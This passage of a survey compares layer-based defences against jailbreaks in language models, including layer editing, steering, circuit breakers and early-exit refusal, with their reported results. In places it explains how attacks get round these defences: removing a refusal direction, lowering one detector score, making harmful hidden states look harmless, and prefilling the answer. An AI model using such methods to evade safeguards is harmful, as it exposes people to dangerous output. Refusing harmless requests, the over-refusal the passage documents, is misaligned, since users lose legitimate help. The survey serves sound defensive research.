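On Mistral, the average attack success rate across the five jailbreaks fell from 97.0% to 11.3% with LED and to 47.6% with LoRA. Zhao and colleagues note that adaptive attacks may defeat other defences, but they report no attacks designed against LED.

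In this comparison, LoRA normally trained additions to every layer. When Zhao and colleagues restricted it to the safety layers, it gave little protection except against GPTFuzzer, so editing the right layers is evidently not enough by itself. They suggest that the key is to train several late layers to refuse instead of only the final output. That is plausible, but LoRA also changes the weights differently from LED, and more training data narrowed the gap between them. Running LED with layer 31 as the only target would separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

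### Does removal show where refusal happens?

Deleting a layer may stop a model from refusing even if that layer does nothing specific to refusal. Early layers help the model understand the prompt, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, and a model that only partly understands a request may miss the reason to refuse it. Deleting layers also gives the later ones unfamiliar input, and the ability to refuse may break more easily than the ability to write fluently.

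The removal test has a good control. Deleting late layers rarely produced harmful answers, so damage to just any layer doesn't cause the effect. But the test can't distinguish layers that recognise harm from layers that supply something the recognition depends on.

Other tests have located refusal in different layers. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, compared hidden states at the last position of the prompt, where the text is the same for every request. At each layer, they measured the angle between the hidden states of two requests, using random pairs that were either both harmless or one harmless and one harmful. In four aligned models, the angles for the two kinds of pair were similar in the first few layers and began to differ in the middle layers. Three of the models had published versions without safety training, which showed no noticeable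 difference.

To find the boundaries of the safety layers more exactly, Li and colleagues multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a constant and counted how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts the model then refused. Llama 2 7B refused 169 before any change. Multiplying layers 6 to 14 by 1.15 raised this to 297, the highest figure they report for any range. When they included layer 5, the count was only 189. They concluded that the safety layers of Llama 2 are 6 to 14 and that the very first layers play no part in recognising malice.

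This range shares only layer 6 with the safety layers that Zhao and colleagues found in the same model, but it also contains layers 13 and 14, which they added because they judged that these layers contribute little to the defence. In the scaling test, enlarging an early layer disturbs everything after it, so the sharp fall when layer 5 was included could reflect that disturbance rather than a lack of connection with safety.

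Li and colleagues also froze their safety layers while fine-tuning the rest of the model. When they fine-tuned all of Llama 2 on harmless examples whose answers began with an agreeable phrase, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.35% to 58.85%. With the safety layers frozen, it rose only to 6.73%. Freezing other runs of layers did not preserve refusal, so the middle layers seem to matter. But when they added 200 harmful examples to 1,000 normal ones, the model answered 68.3% of harmful requests even with the safety layers frozen, so training on enough harmful examples can undo most refusals by changing only the other layers.

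In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) took the opposite approach. They copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, then counted how many prompts the second model refused. They tested two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters per model, using up to 30 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Before the copying, the safety-trained model refused all of these prompts and its counterpart answered them.

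Each layer has an attention part, which mixes information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Copying all the MLP weights restored 63 of 90 refusals in one pair and 42 of 90 in the other. Copying all the attention weights restored 17 and 5. Copying both parts of the first five layers restored only 6 and 1.

Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, always choosing the block that restored the most refusals. In all six searches, layers 8 to 11 came first. In five of the six, adding further blocks sometimes reduced refusals. This makes it difficult to assign each layer its own share of a model's safety.

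There is fairly good evidence that refusal is concentrated in the middle layers, but this doesn't mean that a few layers are enough. In the second pair, the first half of the layers restored 30 of 90 refusals, while none of the five-layer runs that Zong and colleagues tried (first, middle and last) restored more than one. All of these tests also used plain requests rather than jailbreaks, so they show something about which layers' weights ordinary refusal depends on, but give only indirect evidence of how a jailbreak gets round it.

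### Does location tell us where to edit?

Even correctly identifying the layers that decide refusal might not show which layers to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact in a model shows where to edit it. They used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and 652 facts that it could complete correctly, such as the city where the Space Needle stands.

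They located each fact by causal tracing. This method adds random noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model can no longer complete the sentence correctly, then restores the original hidden states at a few neighbouring layers. If the right answer becomes likely again, those hidden states carry the fact. They then replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that rewrites part of one MLP.

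The strength of the tracing effect was a poor guide to where edits would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Edits scored above 96% on average at every tested layer but the last.

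Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up gradually through the layers, so an edit to one layer can override what another contributes. Their result doesn't refute LED, because they studied short factual sentences and two fairly small models, while refusal is a response to a very broad class of requests. But it does mean that the removal test can't justify the choice of layers, which needs evidence from edits.

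Zhao and colleagues provided some evidence of this kind for LED by editing different sets of layers in Mistral and measuring attack success and the MT-Bench score.

| Edited layers | AutoDAN | DeepInception | GPTFuzzer | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85.0% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 17.7% | 39.9% | 13.3% | 12.3% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 24.8% | 43.0% | 15.0% | 19.0% | 7.13 |
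| 26 | 78.8% | 96.2% | 93.6% | 78.4% | 7.04 |
| 2–9 | 6.5% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 5.0% | 6.64 |
| 2–6 and 13–15 | 11.2% | 13.1% | 13.4% | 8.1% | 7.08 |
| 2–6 and 26–28 | 24.6% | 32.7% | 26.7% | 13.4% | 6.78 |

Editing layer 13, which isn't one of Zhao and colleagues' safety layers, worked nearly as well as editing layer 4 and lowered the MT-Bench score less. This weakens their reading of the contrast between layers 4 and 26 as confirmation that early layers are crucial. A simpler explanation is that an edit needs enough layers after it to take effect. A change at layer 26 alters the input to only a few layers before the targets at layers 29 to 31, far fewer than a change at layer 4 or 13 does.

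Editing eight early layers gave the lowest attack success on three of the four jailbreaks, but it lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.26 to 6.64. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the model becoming oversensitive to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Editing layers 13 to 15 instead of layers 7 to 9 recovered most of the lost score.

The set with late layers (26 to 28) did worse than layer 4 alone on three of the four attacks, although it included layer 4. This agrees with what Zong and colleagues found when they combined blocks. The table has no row for layers 13 to 15 alone, or for eight layers from the middle, so it's unclear how much the safety layers add to what the middle layers could do without them. On this evidence, editing early or middle layers is a reasonable rule, and it is better supported than editing the layers that the removal test finds.

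### Editing the toxic layers themselves

Layer-AdvPatcher changes the late layers, which LED does not edit. In *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if a few layers push the model towards answering "Sure", training should remove that tendency in those layers and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

They also read out each layer as words, but with a different toxic score. They add up the probabilities of ten agreeable words, including "sure", "yes", "glad" and "happy", and average the total over 100 harmful prompts. They report a spike at layer 28 in Mistral and across layers 21 to 24 in Llama 2, but they edit layers 29 and 30 in Mistral and 30 and 31 in Llama 2. Counting from 1 instead of 0 could account for the difference in Mistral, but not in Llama 2.

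The method then makes the model worse before making it better. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tune the most toxic layer to produce harmful answers, delete about 10% of the tokens in each harmful prompt at random, and collect what the altered model writes. This gives them a varied set of harmful answers to train against. They return to the original model and update the chosen layers with three aims:

- make the collected harmful answers less likely, by running the usual training step in reverse
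- make random harmless text more likely as the response to a harmful prompt
- keep the next-token distribution on ordinary text close to the original

The update is also selective within a layer. On Mistral, it changes only two of the attention matrices and a normalisation step. Updating everything in a layer led to the highest attack success rates.

The results are mixed at best. On Mistral, the average harm score on the five-point scale fell from 3.88 to 3.22 for GCG and from 4.42 to 3.65 for PAIR. But the attack success rate rose from 41.35% to 58.65% for GCG and from 62.5% to 75% for PAIR. DeepInception hardly changed on either measure. On Llama 2, GCG and PAIR became slightly less successful, but DeepInception's success rate rose from 62% to 70%. Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless describe their framework as reducing both harmfulness and attack success.

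The two measures clearly count different things. Undefended Mistral had an average harm score of 3.14 on plain AdvBench requests but a success rate of only 5.77%. If every failed attempt had received the lowest harm score, the average would have been at most 1.23. One possible reason for the later divergence is that training towards random text produces answers that are neither harmful nor recognisable as refusals, which a keyword judge would count as successes.

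The edit barely changed Mistral's ordinary abilities. Its average on Just-Eval, which rates answer quality on a five-point scale, fell from 4.539 to 4.532, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 49.27% to 49.66%. The weak protection is consistent with the poor result for layer 26 in LED's own tests, but the two methods train for different things, so the depth of the edit may not be the reason.

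### Linking particular words to a refusal

*DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) makes a smaller and more direct change than LED. It treats one matrix in each MLP as a memory that maps one vector, the key, to another, the value. It then edits the matrix so that the key for a word such as "bomb" maps to a value that leads to a refusal.

First, GPT-4 picks the most harmful word or phrase in each of 200 requests from the HarmBench benchmark and writes five sentences that contain it. The average of its keys in those sentences becomes the key to edit. An optimiser then searches for a value that makes the model answer the harmful request with a fixed refusal sentence.

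A penalty discourages the model from refusing whenever the word appears. It uses the question "What is a bomb?", or the equivalent for another word, and measures how far the edit shifts the next-token distribution, with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is zero if nothing changes. If the original model gave "A" 80% and "Sorry" 20%, and the edited model gave each 50%, it would be

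0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22

Wang and colleagues multiply this by 0.0625 and add it to the loss for the refusal, so the penalty is fairly gentle.

Finally, a formula gives the new matrix in one step, without further training:

W′ = W + R·Kᵀ·(C + K·Kᵀ)⁻¹

K holds the keys, and R is the difference between the desired values and the current ones. C summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text and is there to protect what the model already knows. Suppose the matrices are single numbers, where W is 2, the key is 1 and the desired value is 5, so R is 3. If C is 0.5, W rises by 3/1.5 = 2, to 4. If C is 5, meaning that similar keys are common in ordinary text, W rises by only 3/6 = 0.5, to 2.5.

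In DELMAN, Wang and colleagues spread the update over layers 7 and 8 of Llama 2 and Vicuna. They took these layers from MEMIT, a method for editing facts, and did not search for safety layers. Over three attacks and four sets of harmful requests, average attack success fell from 82.1% to 6.7% on Vicuna and from 23.2% to 0.1% on Llama 2. The MT-Bench score rose from 6.77 to 6.84 on Vicuna but fell from 6.89 to 6.31 on Llama 2. An edit can therefore succeed without a search for safety layers, but location may still matter, since layers 7 and 8 fall within the range that Li and colleagues found for Llama 2.

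Wang and colleagues also reimplemented LED. Their version reduced attack success on Vicuna to 8.8% but cut the model's MT-Bench score to 3.70. They say LED struggles with requests from datasets it wasn't trained on. On Vicuna, the evidence for this is mainly one result, a 34% success rate for GCG on JailbreakBench, compared with 17% under DELMAN. With LED, the other eleven attack success rates were between 3% and 11%.

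As a control for DELMAN, Wang and colleagues edited Llama 2 again, but linked the refusal to the third-to-last word of each request instead of the harmful one. This reduced GCG's success rate from 39–46% without a defence to 1–3%, almost as low as with the harmful words. The model's MT-Bench score fell to 5.09, so choosing harmful words helps to keep the model useful, but most of the protection against GCG doesn't depend on it. The edit may make the model more likely to refuse in general, which would also help explain why an edit for one category of harm often protected against others.

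If so, the damage should appear in harmless requests that contain alarming words. The KL penalty covers only questions of the form "What is a bomb?", but a user might ask how bomb disposal robots work. Wang and colleagues tested DELMAN on MT-Bench and seven ordinary language tasks, but not on a benchmark for over-refusal such as XSTest.

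## Steering and circuit breakers: changing the hidden states

LED and DELMAN edit the weights once, and the edit affects every prompt. Steering instead changes the hidden states while the model runs, usually by adding a vector at chosen layers. A steering defence can check the prompt first and steer only some conversations.

Steering differs less from editing the weights when it treats every prompt the same way. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) shows that removing one direction from all of a model's hidden states is equivalent to a permanent change in its weight matrices. Steering therefore has the greatest advantage over editing when it depends on the prompt. Circuit breakers combine the two approaches by permanently changing the weights through training that targets the hidden states.

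### A refusal direction in two dimensions

Arditi and colleagues looked for the direction that separates prompts a model refuses from prompts it answers. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and subtracted one average hidden state from the other:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They calculated this vector at every layer for each token that the chat format places after the user's instruction, then kept the vector that worked best on a separate set of prompts.

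Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. Two harmless prompts have the states (1, 1) and (3, 3), and two harmful ones have (1, 5) and (3, 7). The averages are (2, 2) and (2, 6), and subtracting the first from the second gives r = (0, 4). The first number varies within each group but has the same average in both, so it cancels out.

Steering adds r to a hidden state h, multiplied by a strength λ:

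h′ = h + λ·r

A jailbreak might have the state (2, 3), close enough to the harmless prompts to get an answer. With λ = 1, steering moves it to (2, 7), among the prompts that the model refuses. But the same addition moves the harmless prompt at (3, 3) to (3, 7), where one of the harmful prompts was before steering. The later layers can't distinguish this state from the harmful prompt's original state, so the model refuses the harmless prompt too.

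The real models behaved the same way. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction at one layer, the models refused even harmless instructions. Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction made the models answer many harmful requests.

Choosing a better direction may not solve the problem. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 groups of refusals, including those for safety, lack of ability and unclear requests. Each group had its own direction, but steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The more promising remedies therefore control which prompts trigger steering.

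### Steering only when a condition holds

Conditional activation steering (CAST) adds a switch. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, write it as

h′ = h + f(s)·α·v

where v is the vector that causes refusals, α is its strength, and f(s) is either 1 or 0. The value s measures how well the hidden state lines up with a second vector, c, which represents the condition "this prompt is harmful".

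Lee and colleagues computed the two vectors from different data. For v, they combined 100 everyday instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a helpful answer, and compared the hidden states at those openings. For c, they compared 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They computed both vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the examples differ most, instead of a difference of means.

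To get s, the method projects h onto c, which keeps only the part of h that lies along c, and calculates the cosine similarity between h and that projection. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If c is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), the projection is (3, 0) and s is 9/(5 × 3) = 0.6. A hidden state of (−3, 4) also gives 0.6, so this formula ignores whether h points along c or against it. (In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a further function to the projection.)

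An automatic search then picks the layer, the threshold and whether steering starts above or below that threshold. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, it chose layer 7 and a similarity below 0.048. A prompt can meet the "harmful" condition because its similarity to the harmful vector is low, so s is more a calibrated signal than a direct measure of harm.

The code checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, the code adds v at every later step of the answer.

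Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful requests from the Sorry-Bench benchmark and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. The table shows the share of prompts that four of these models refused.

| Model | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, no steering | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
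| Zephyr Beta | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Danube 3 | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

The condition removes nearly all the over-refusal, but it usually also removes some refusals of harmful requests. However, this was an easy test of the condition. Lee and colleagues generated the harmful training prompts from Sorry-Bench questions and took the harmless prompts from Alpaca in both training and testing, so c may partly capture the difference between the two datasets. The harmful prompts also had no jailbreak applied.

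Other teams got much worse results from CAST. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, applied it to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and all three scored 0% on two mathematics benchmarks. The researchers think CAST mistook the problems for malicious prompts. By contrast, in tests on reducing toxic text, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) found that CAST's switch often prevented steering altogether, especially in Gemma 2 2B.

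Both teams were promoting rival methods and may not have found the best settings. Even so, a badly placed threshold would be expected to cause both failures, and Lee and colleagues themselves call the method highly sensitive to its settings. Useful thresholds lay between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro and between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr.

### JBShield's two concepts

*JBShield* (2025) uses two conditions instead of one. Its "toxic" concept represents harmful content, and its "jailbreak" concept represents whatever an attack adds to a harmful request. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes the detector in detail.

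JBShield's calibration starts with three sets of prompts: harmless ones, plainly harmful ones, and jailbreaks from one family of attacks, such as GCG. To find a direction for the toxic concept, it subtracts the hidden states of harmless prompts from those of harmful prompts, pair by pair, and takes the direction that best summarises the differences. For the jailbreak concept, it does the same with jailbreaks and plainly harmful prompts. For each concept, it uses the layer where the two groups' hidden states are least similar on average.

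When a new prompt arrives, the detector subtracts a calibration average from the prompt's hidden state and measures how closely the result aligns with the toxicity and jailbreak directions. It flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. A plain request for help with fraud should score highly only for toxicity, so the detector should not flag it and the model has to refuse it on its own. Harmless role-play might score highly only for jailbreak, so it should also pass.

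The double condition should reduce false alarms, but it also lets an attacker evade detection by lowering only one of the scores. Derya and Sunar exploit this weakness in an attack tuned against JBShield. They also point out that the jailbreak layer depends on the family of attack, so the defender would need to know which family to expect.

The second part of JBShield steers the hidden states. It strengthens the toxic concept and weakens the jailbreak concept, so that the prompt looks more like the plainly harmful requests that an aligned model already refuses. Both changes seem to help, since the average attack success rate across five models rose to 12% without the change to the toxic concept and 13% without the change to the jailbreak concept. Weakening the jailbreak concept mattered more for Vicuna 13B, while strengthening the toxic concept mattered more for Mistral 7B.

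### Steering that leaves harmless states where they are

AlphaSteer has no on-off switch. Sheng and colleagues replace the fixed vector with one calculated from the hidden state itself:

h′ = h + λ·Δ·h

Here Δ is a matrix. The product Δ·h should be close to zero for harmless prompts, so that almost nothing changes, and close to the refusal direction r for harmful prompts.

The first job relies on the null space of the harmless hidden states, which consists of the directions in which those states have no component. Sheng and colleagues build a matrix P that keeps only the part of a hidden state lying in that space. They then write Δ as Δ̃·P, where Δ̃ is a matrix they can choose freely. If P maps a harmless state to zero, so does Δ, whatever Δ̃ they choose.

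Regression handles the second job by finding the Δ̃ that minimises

‖Δ̃·P·H − R‖ + α·‖Δ̃·P‖

H contains the hidden states of harmful prompts, and R contains one copy of r for each prompt. The first term is the error in reproducing r, and the second penalises large values that would overfit the training prompts.

The earlier example shows how this works. The harmless states, (1, 1) and (3, 3), both lie on a diagonal line, so P keeps only what is at right angles to that line. It turns both harmless states into (0, 0) and both harmful states, (1, 5) and (3, 7), into (−2, 2). If we ignore the second term, the regression then needs a matrix that turns (−2, 2) into r, which is (0, 4). The whole calculation comes down to a simple rule:

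Δ·h = (0, second number − first number)

The harmful prompts get the full push of (0, 4) and the harmless ones get none. A jailbreak at (2, 3) gets only (0, 1), so the operator would have to raise λ to 4 to give it the full push. At that strength, an unfamiliar harmless prompt at (2, 2.5) would get a push of (0, 2). The method is guaranteed to leave a state unchanged only if that state lies on the line.

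The hidden states of real harmless prompts probably vary at least slightly in almost every direction, which would leave no exact null space. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the directions in which these states are weakest as the null space, so AlphaSteer still changes harmless states, but very little.

They tested seven kinds of jailbreak based on 100 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the average attack success rate, the share of XSTest's harmless prompts answered, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It includes their re-tests of CAST and circuit breakers. (For Llama, some of the averages they report differ by up to three points from the mean of the individual results.)

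| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B, ASR | Llama, XSTest answered | Llama, GSM8K | Qwen 2.5 7B, ASR | Qwen, XSTest answered | Qwen, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 92.4% | 81% | 79.4% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 0% | 4.0% | 65% | 0% | 71.6% | 1% |
| CAST | 19.4% | 90.0% | 0% | 32.7% | 93.6% | 0% |
| Circuit breakers | 15.6% | 84.8% | 48% | 13.4% | 72.8% | 17% |
| AlphaSteer | 8.1% | 91.2% | 84% | 2.7% | 95.6% | 95% |

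AlphaSteer has the best combination of results on both models. On Gemma 2 9B, it cut the average attack success rate from 75.3% to 1.8%. Its weakest result was on Llama against Cipher, an attack that hides the request in a code, where it cut the success rate from 100% to 37%. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know how well the method works on larger models or on models trained to reason at length.

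An attacker can evade any method that steers only suspicious-looking hidden states by finding a harmful prompt whose state looks harmless. In the example, a harmful prompt with the state (4, 4) would get no push. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) argues more generally that a defence which compares a hidden state with a harmless reference at one layer can't stop an attack that makes the state fit the reference. This is almost true by definition, and it doesn't establish how hard such an attack is to find. Mitra also ran experiments in which the attacker wrote the start of the model's answer. According to a note on the paper's second version, errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results unsupported but don't affect the theoretical argument.

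### Inserting an extra embedding

*Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, AAAI, 2026) presents DDPO, a method that inserts an extra hidden state beside those of the user's words and leaves the originals unchanged. DDPO calculates this added vector afresh for each prompt from the model's own intermediate layers, whereas earlier methods placed the same defensive text or vector next to every prompt.

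The software first adds an empty placeholder to the prompt and hides it from the model's attention. The prompt passes through the first N layers as usual. A small two-layer network then takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token and produces a defensive vector, or embedding. This embedding replaces the placeholder and is visible to attention from layer N + 1 onward. The software calculates it once and keeps it for the whole answer.

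Training changes only the small network. The loss is

loss = λ₁·(loss on harmful prompts) + λ₂·(loss on harmless prompts)

where the target is a fixed refusal for harmful prompts and a helpful answer for harmless ones. AlphaSteer separates the two groups with a matrix that acts on one hidden state at a time. DDPO instead learns from the finished answers, so training can find any embedding that makes the remaining layers produce the right text.

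To choose N, Obidov and colleagues look for the layer with the lowest average cosine similarity between harmful and harmless prompts, much as JBShield does. This is a rough guide to how well a layer separates the two groups, because the average could also be low in a layer where all prompts differ widely from one another. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their search for safety layers by comparing pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt with pairs of harmless prompts.

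Obidov and colleagues tested DDPO on five models with nine kinds of harmful prompt, including GCG, PAIR and plain requests. Their harmless prompts included some that only sound dangerous, such as one from a user who had "bombed" a test. They report that DDPO clearly outperformed fixed defensive prompts, especially on weakly aligned models and on ambiguous harmless requests. The small network learns from labelled examples, and its performance may depend heavily on which examples are used, so an independent replication would be useful.

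### Circuit breakers: training harmful states out of line

Circuit-breaker training disrupts the hidden states a model uses to write harmful text. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argues that although attacks vary endlessly, these states should be much the same whichever attack produced them. Disrupting them should therefore leave the model unable to continue a harmful answer even after it has started one.

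The training needs a set of harmful text and a retain set of material that the model should handle as before. For models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues delete the user's request from the harmful examples, leaving only the harmful answer. Otherwise the hidden states might represent a refusal, and the training would disrupt that instead. The retain set includes ordinary conversations, XSTest prompts and, for Llama 3, additional refusals.

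A frozen copy of the original model and the model in training process the same text. Their hidden states, h_old and h_new, go into two losses:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)), on harmful text

retain loss = ‖h_new − h_old‖, on text from the retain set

At the start of training, h_new equals h_old, so the rerouting loss is 1. If h_old is (3, 4) and training moves h_new to (4, −3), the two are at right angles, so the loss is 0. Moving h_new further, to (−3, −4), leaves the loss at 0 because the formula replaces negative values with zero. The retain loss is the ordinary distance between the two states. If a harmless state moves from (1, 1) to (1, 2), the retain loss is 1.

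The total changes during training:

total = α·(1 − t/2T)·(rerouting loss) + α·(t/2T)·(retain loss)

Here t is the current training step, T is the total number of steps and α sets the overall scale. The rerouting loss has almost all the weight at first, and by the end the two losses count equally. Training therefore disrupts the harmful states first and increasingly protects the harmless ones.

A circuit breaker's rerouting loss moves the hidden state away from its old direction but doesn't specify a refusal, so an interrupted answer may turn into nonsense. LED, by contrast, trains late layers to favour refusal words. For circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues suggest future work on steering the hidden states towards a refusal direction or an end marker.

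Although the losses measure hidden states, the training changes a set of LoRA weights. After training, no extra code reads the prompt, tests a condition or adds a vector, and generating an answer takes no additional computation. The defence therefore belongs with the weight edits, even though its effect depends on the text the model is processing.

Zou and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench requests. For Mistral, they compared it with adversarial training, which trains a model against GCG attacks. "Prefilling" in the table means that the attacker writes the start of the answer. The average covers all ten tests, five of which are not in the table.

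| Test (ASR) | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral, adversarial training | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
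| Average of ten | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The prefilling results are the most informative because Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which prefilling bypasses. Circuit breakers still worked because they act on the hidden states that produce the rest of the answer. Adversarial training did slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack used in that training, but much worse against PAIR and prefilling.

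These figures may be too favourable. Schwinn and Geisler later broke the defence with a stronger version of one of the original attacks (*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, 2024).

In the original tests, the models lost almost no usefulness. On MT-Bench, Mistral's score fell from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama 3's from 8.05 to 8.00. Sheng and colleagues found much larger losses with other models. GSM8K scores fell from 81% to 48% on Llama 3.1 and from 96% to 17% on Qwen 2.5, though only from 79% to 73% on Gemma 2. These losses could be due to too little mathematics in the retain set, since the retain loss protects only what that set represents, or to settings that didn't suit the new models.

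XSTest is also a poor test of over-refusal for the models that Zou and colleagues trained, because their retain set included its prompts.

### Costs that a knowledge test can miss

Steering may make a model less useful without lowering its score on knowledge tests, and Mitra claimed to have found an example. Every method scored 51.6% on 250 questions from the knowledge test MMLU. But when Mitra added a fixed refusal vector to Mistral's hidden states, the share of harmless questions answered with unnecessary disclaimers rose from 20% to 36%. With CAST, AlphaSteer and a similar conditional method, it stayed at 20% to 21%. Mitra concluded that the harm from steering appears as hedging, which MMLU doesn't measure.

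Mitra later reported coding errors that leave this result unsupported too. The identical MMLU scores were already surprising, because steering strong enough to change how a model answers everyday questions would normally also change at least a few multiple-choice answers.

The broader idea has better support in the results of Sheng and colleagues, although they did not count disclaimers. They also tested a method called Surgical, which removes the part of the refusal vector associated with false refusals and adds the rest to every prompt. On Llama 3.1, it barely affected mathematics scores, which went from 81% to 80% on GSM8K and from 45% to 48% on MATH, a harder test. But the model answered only 62.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, down from 92.4%, a drop that the mathematics scores did not reveal.

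Checking only for over-refusal can be just as misleading. CAST barely changed Llama's XSTest result but reduced its mathematics scores to zero. The same method can also fail on different tests depending on the model. With the refusal vector applied to every prompt, Llama answered only 4% of the XSTest prompts but still solved 65% of the GSM8K problems. Qwen answered 71.6% of the XSTest prompts but solved 1% of the GSM8K problems.

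## Early-exit generation: refusing on the evidence of the first layers

EEG-Defender (EEG stands for "early exit generation") reads the hidden states that a model uses to write its answer, to determine before the first word whether the model should answer. Unlike steering and circuit breakers, it doesn't change those states.

### Two meanings of early exit

Most research on early exit uses it to make models faster. After "The capital of France is", a model may already give "Paris" a very high probability halfway through its layers, so running the other half would not change the answer. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) gives a rule for when to stop. At each layer, the software can compute a next-token distribution and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the software takes the most probable token at that layer and skips the rest. Otherwise it runs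 the next layer.

*Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) traces this approach to a framework that Elbayad and colleagues introduced in 2020. *EE-LLM* (2023) uses the highest probability in the distribution as its confidence score and reports that generation was often at least twice as fast.

Conventional early-exit systems decide for each token whether to generate it from an intermediate layer. EEG-Defender uses the early layers only to decide whether to refuse the prompt, and it exits by returning a stock refusal. If a prompt passes, the model still runs all its layers for every token, so exiting early saves computation only on refused prompts.

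An answer taken from an early layer isn't necessarily safer than one from the last layer. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, added exits after layers 15, 18 and 21 of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained each exit to imitate the full model's next-token distribution and left the model unchanged. They ran the GCG attack against each exit, with 50 harmful requests from each of two benchmarks.

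On Llama 2, the attack succeeded in 36% and 46% of cases on the two benchmarks when the model exited at layer 15, against 44% and 54% for the full model. On Llama 3, it succeeded in 4% and 2% of cases at layer 15, against 28% on both benchmarks for the full model. Najmuldeen and Mousavi link the Llama 3 result to how little ability the model has at that depth. At layer 15, it scored 31.0% on the knowledge test MMLU, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while the full model scored 62.1%.

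Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the exit at layer 18 scored 61.4% on MMLU, yet the attack succeeded in only 12% and 0% of cases. But that exit did much worse than the full model on other tests, so it may have been less able to follow a harmful instruction.

### How the layers vote

Zhao and colleagues (the EEG-Defender team, not the LED team) start with ToxicChat, a collection of 5,082 prompts that people typed into an online demo of Vicuna. Its compilers labelled 384 of them harmful. Zhao and colleagues run the harmful prompts through the model they want to protect and keep only those it refuses, which leaves 302 prompts for Llama 2 and 140 for Vicuna. The refused prompts form one group and the harmless prompts form the other.

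Zhao and colleagues average the hidden states of each group at each layer, giving two mean vectors per layer, called prototypes. A prototype classifier assigns a new item to the group with the nearer prototype. They chose this simple method because they had few refused prompts to learn from.

They measure the distance between a hidden state e and a prototype g as

d(e, g) = 1 − (e·g)/(‖e‖·‖g‖)

The distance is one minus the cosine similarity, so it depends on the vectors' direction and not their length. Suppose a layer's hidden states have only two numbers. Two harmless prompts at (3, 3) and (5, 3) give a prototype of (4, 3), and two refused prompts at (−1, 5) and (1, 5) give (0, 5). A new prompt at (5, 12) has a distance of 0.14 from the harmless prototype and 0.08 from the refused one, so this layer counts as a vote for "harmful".

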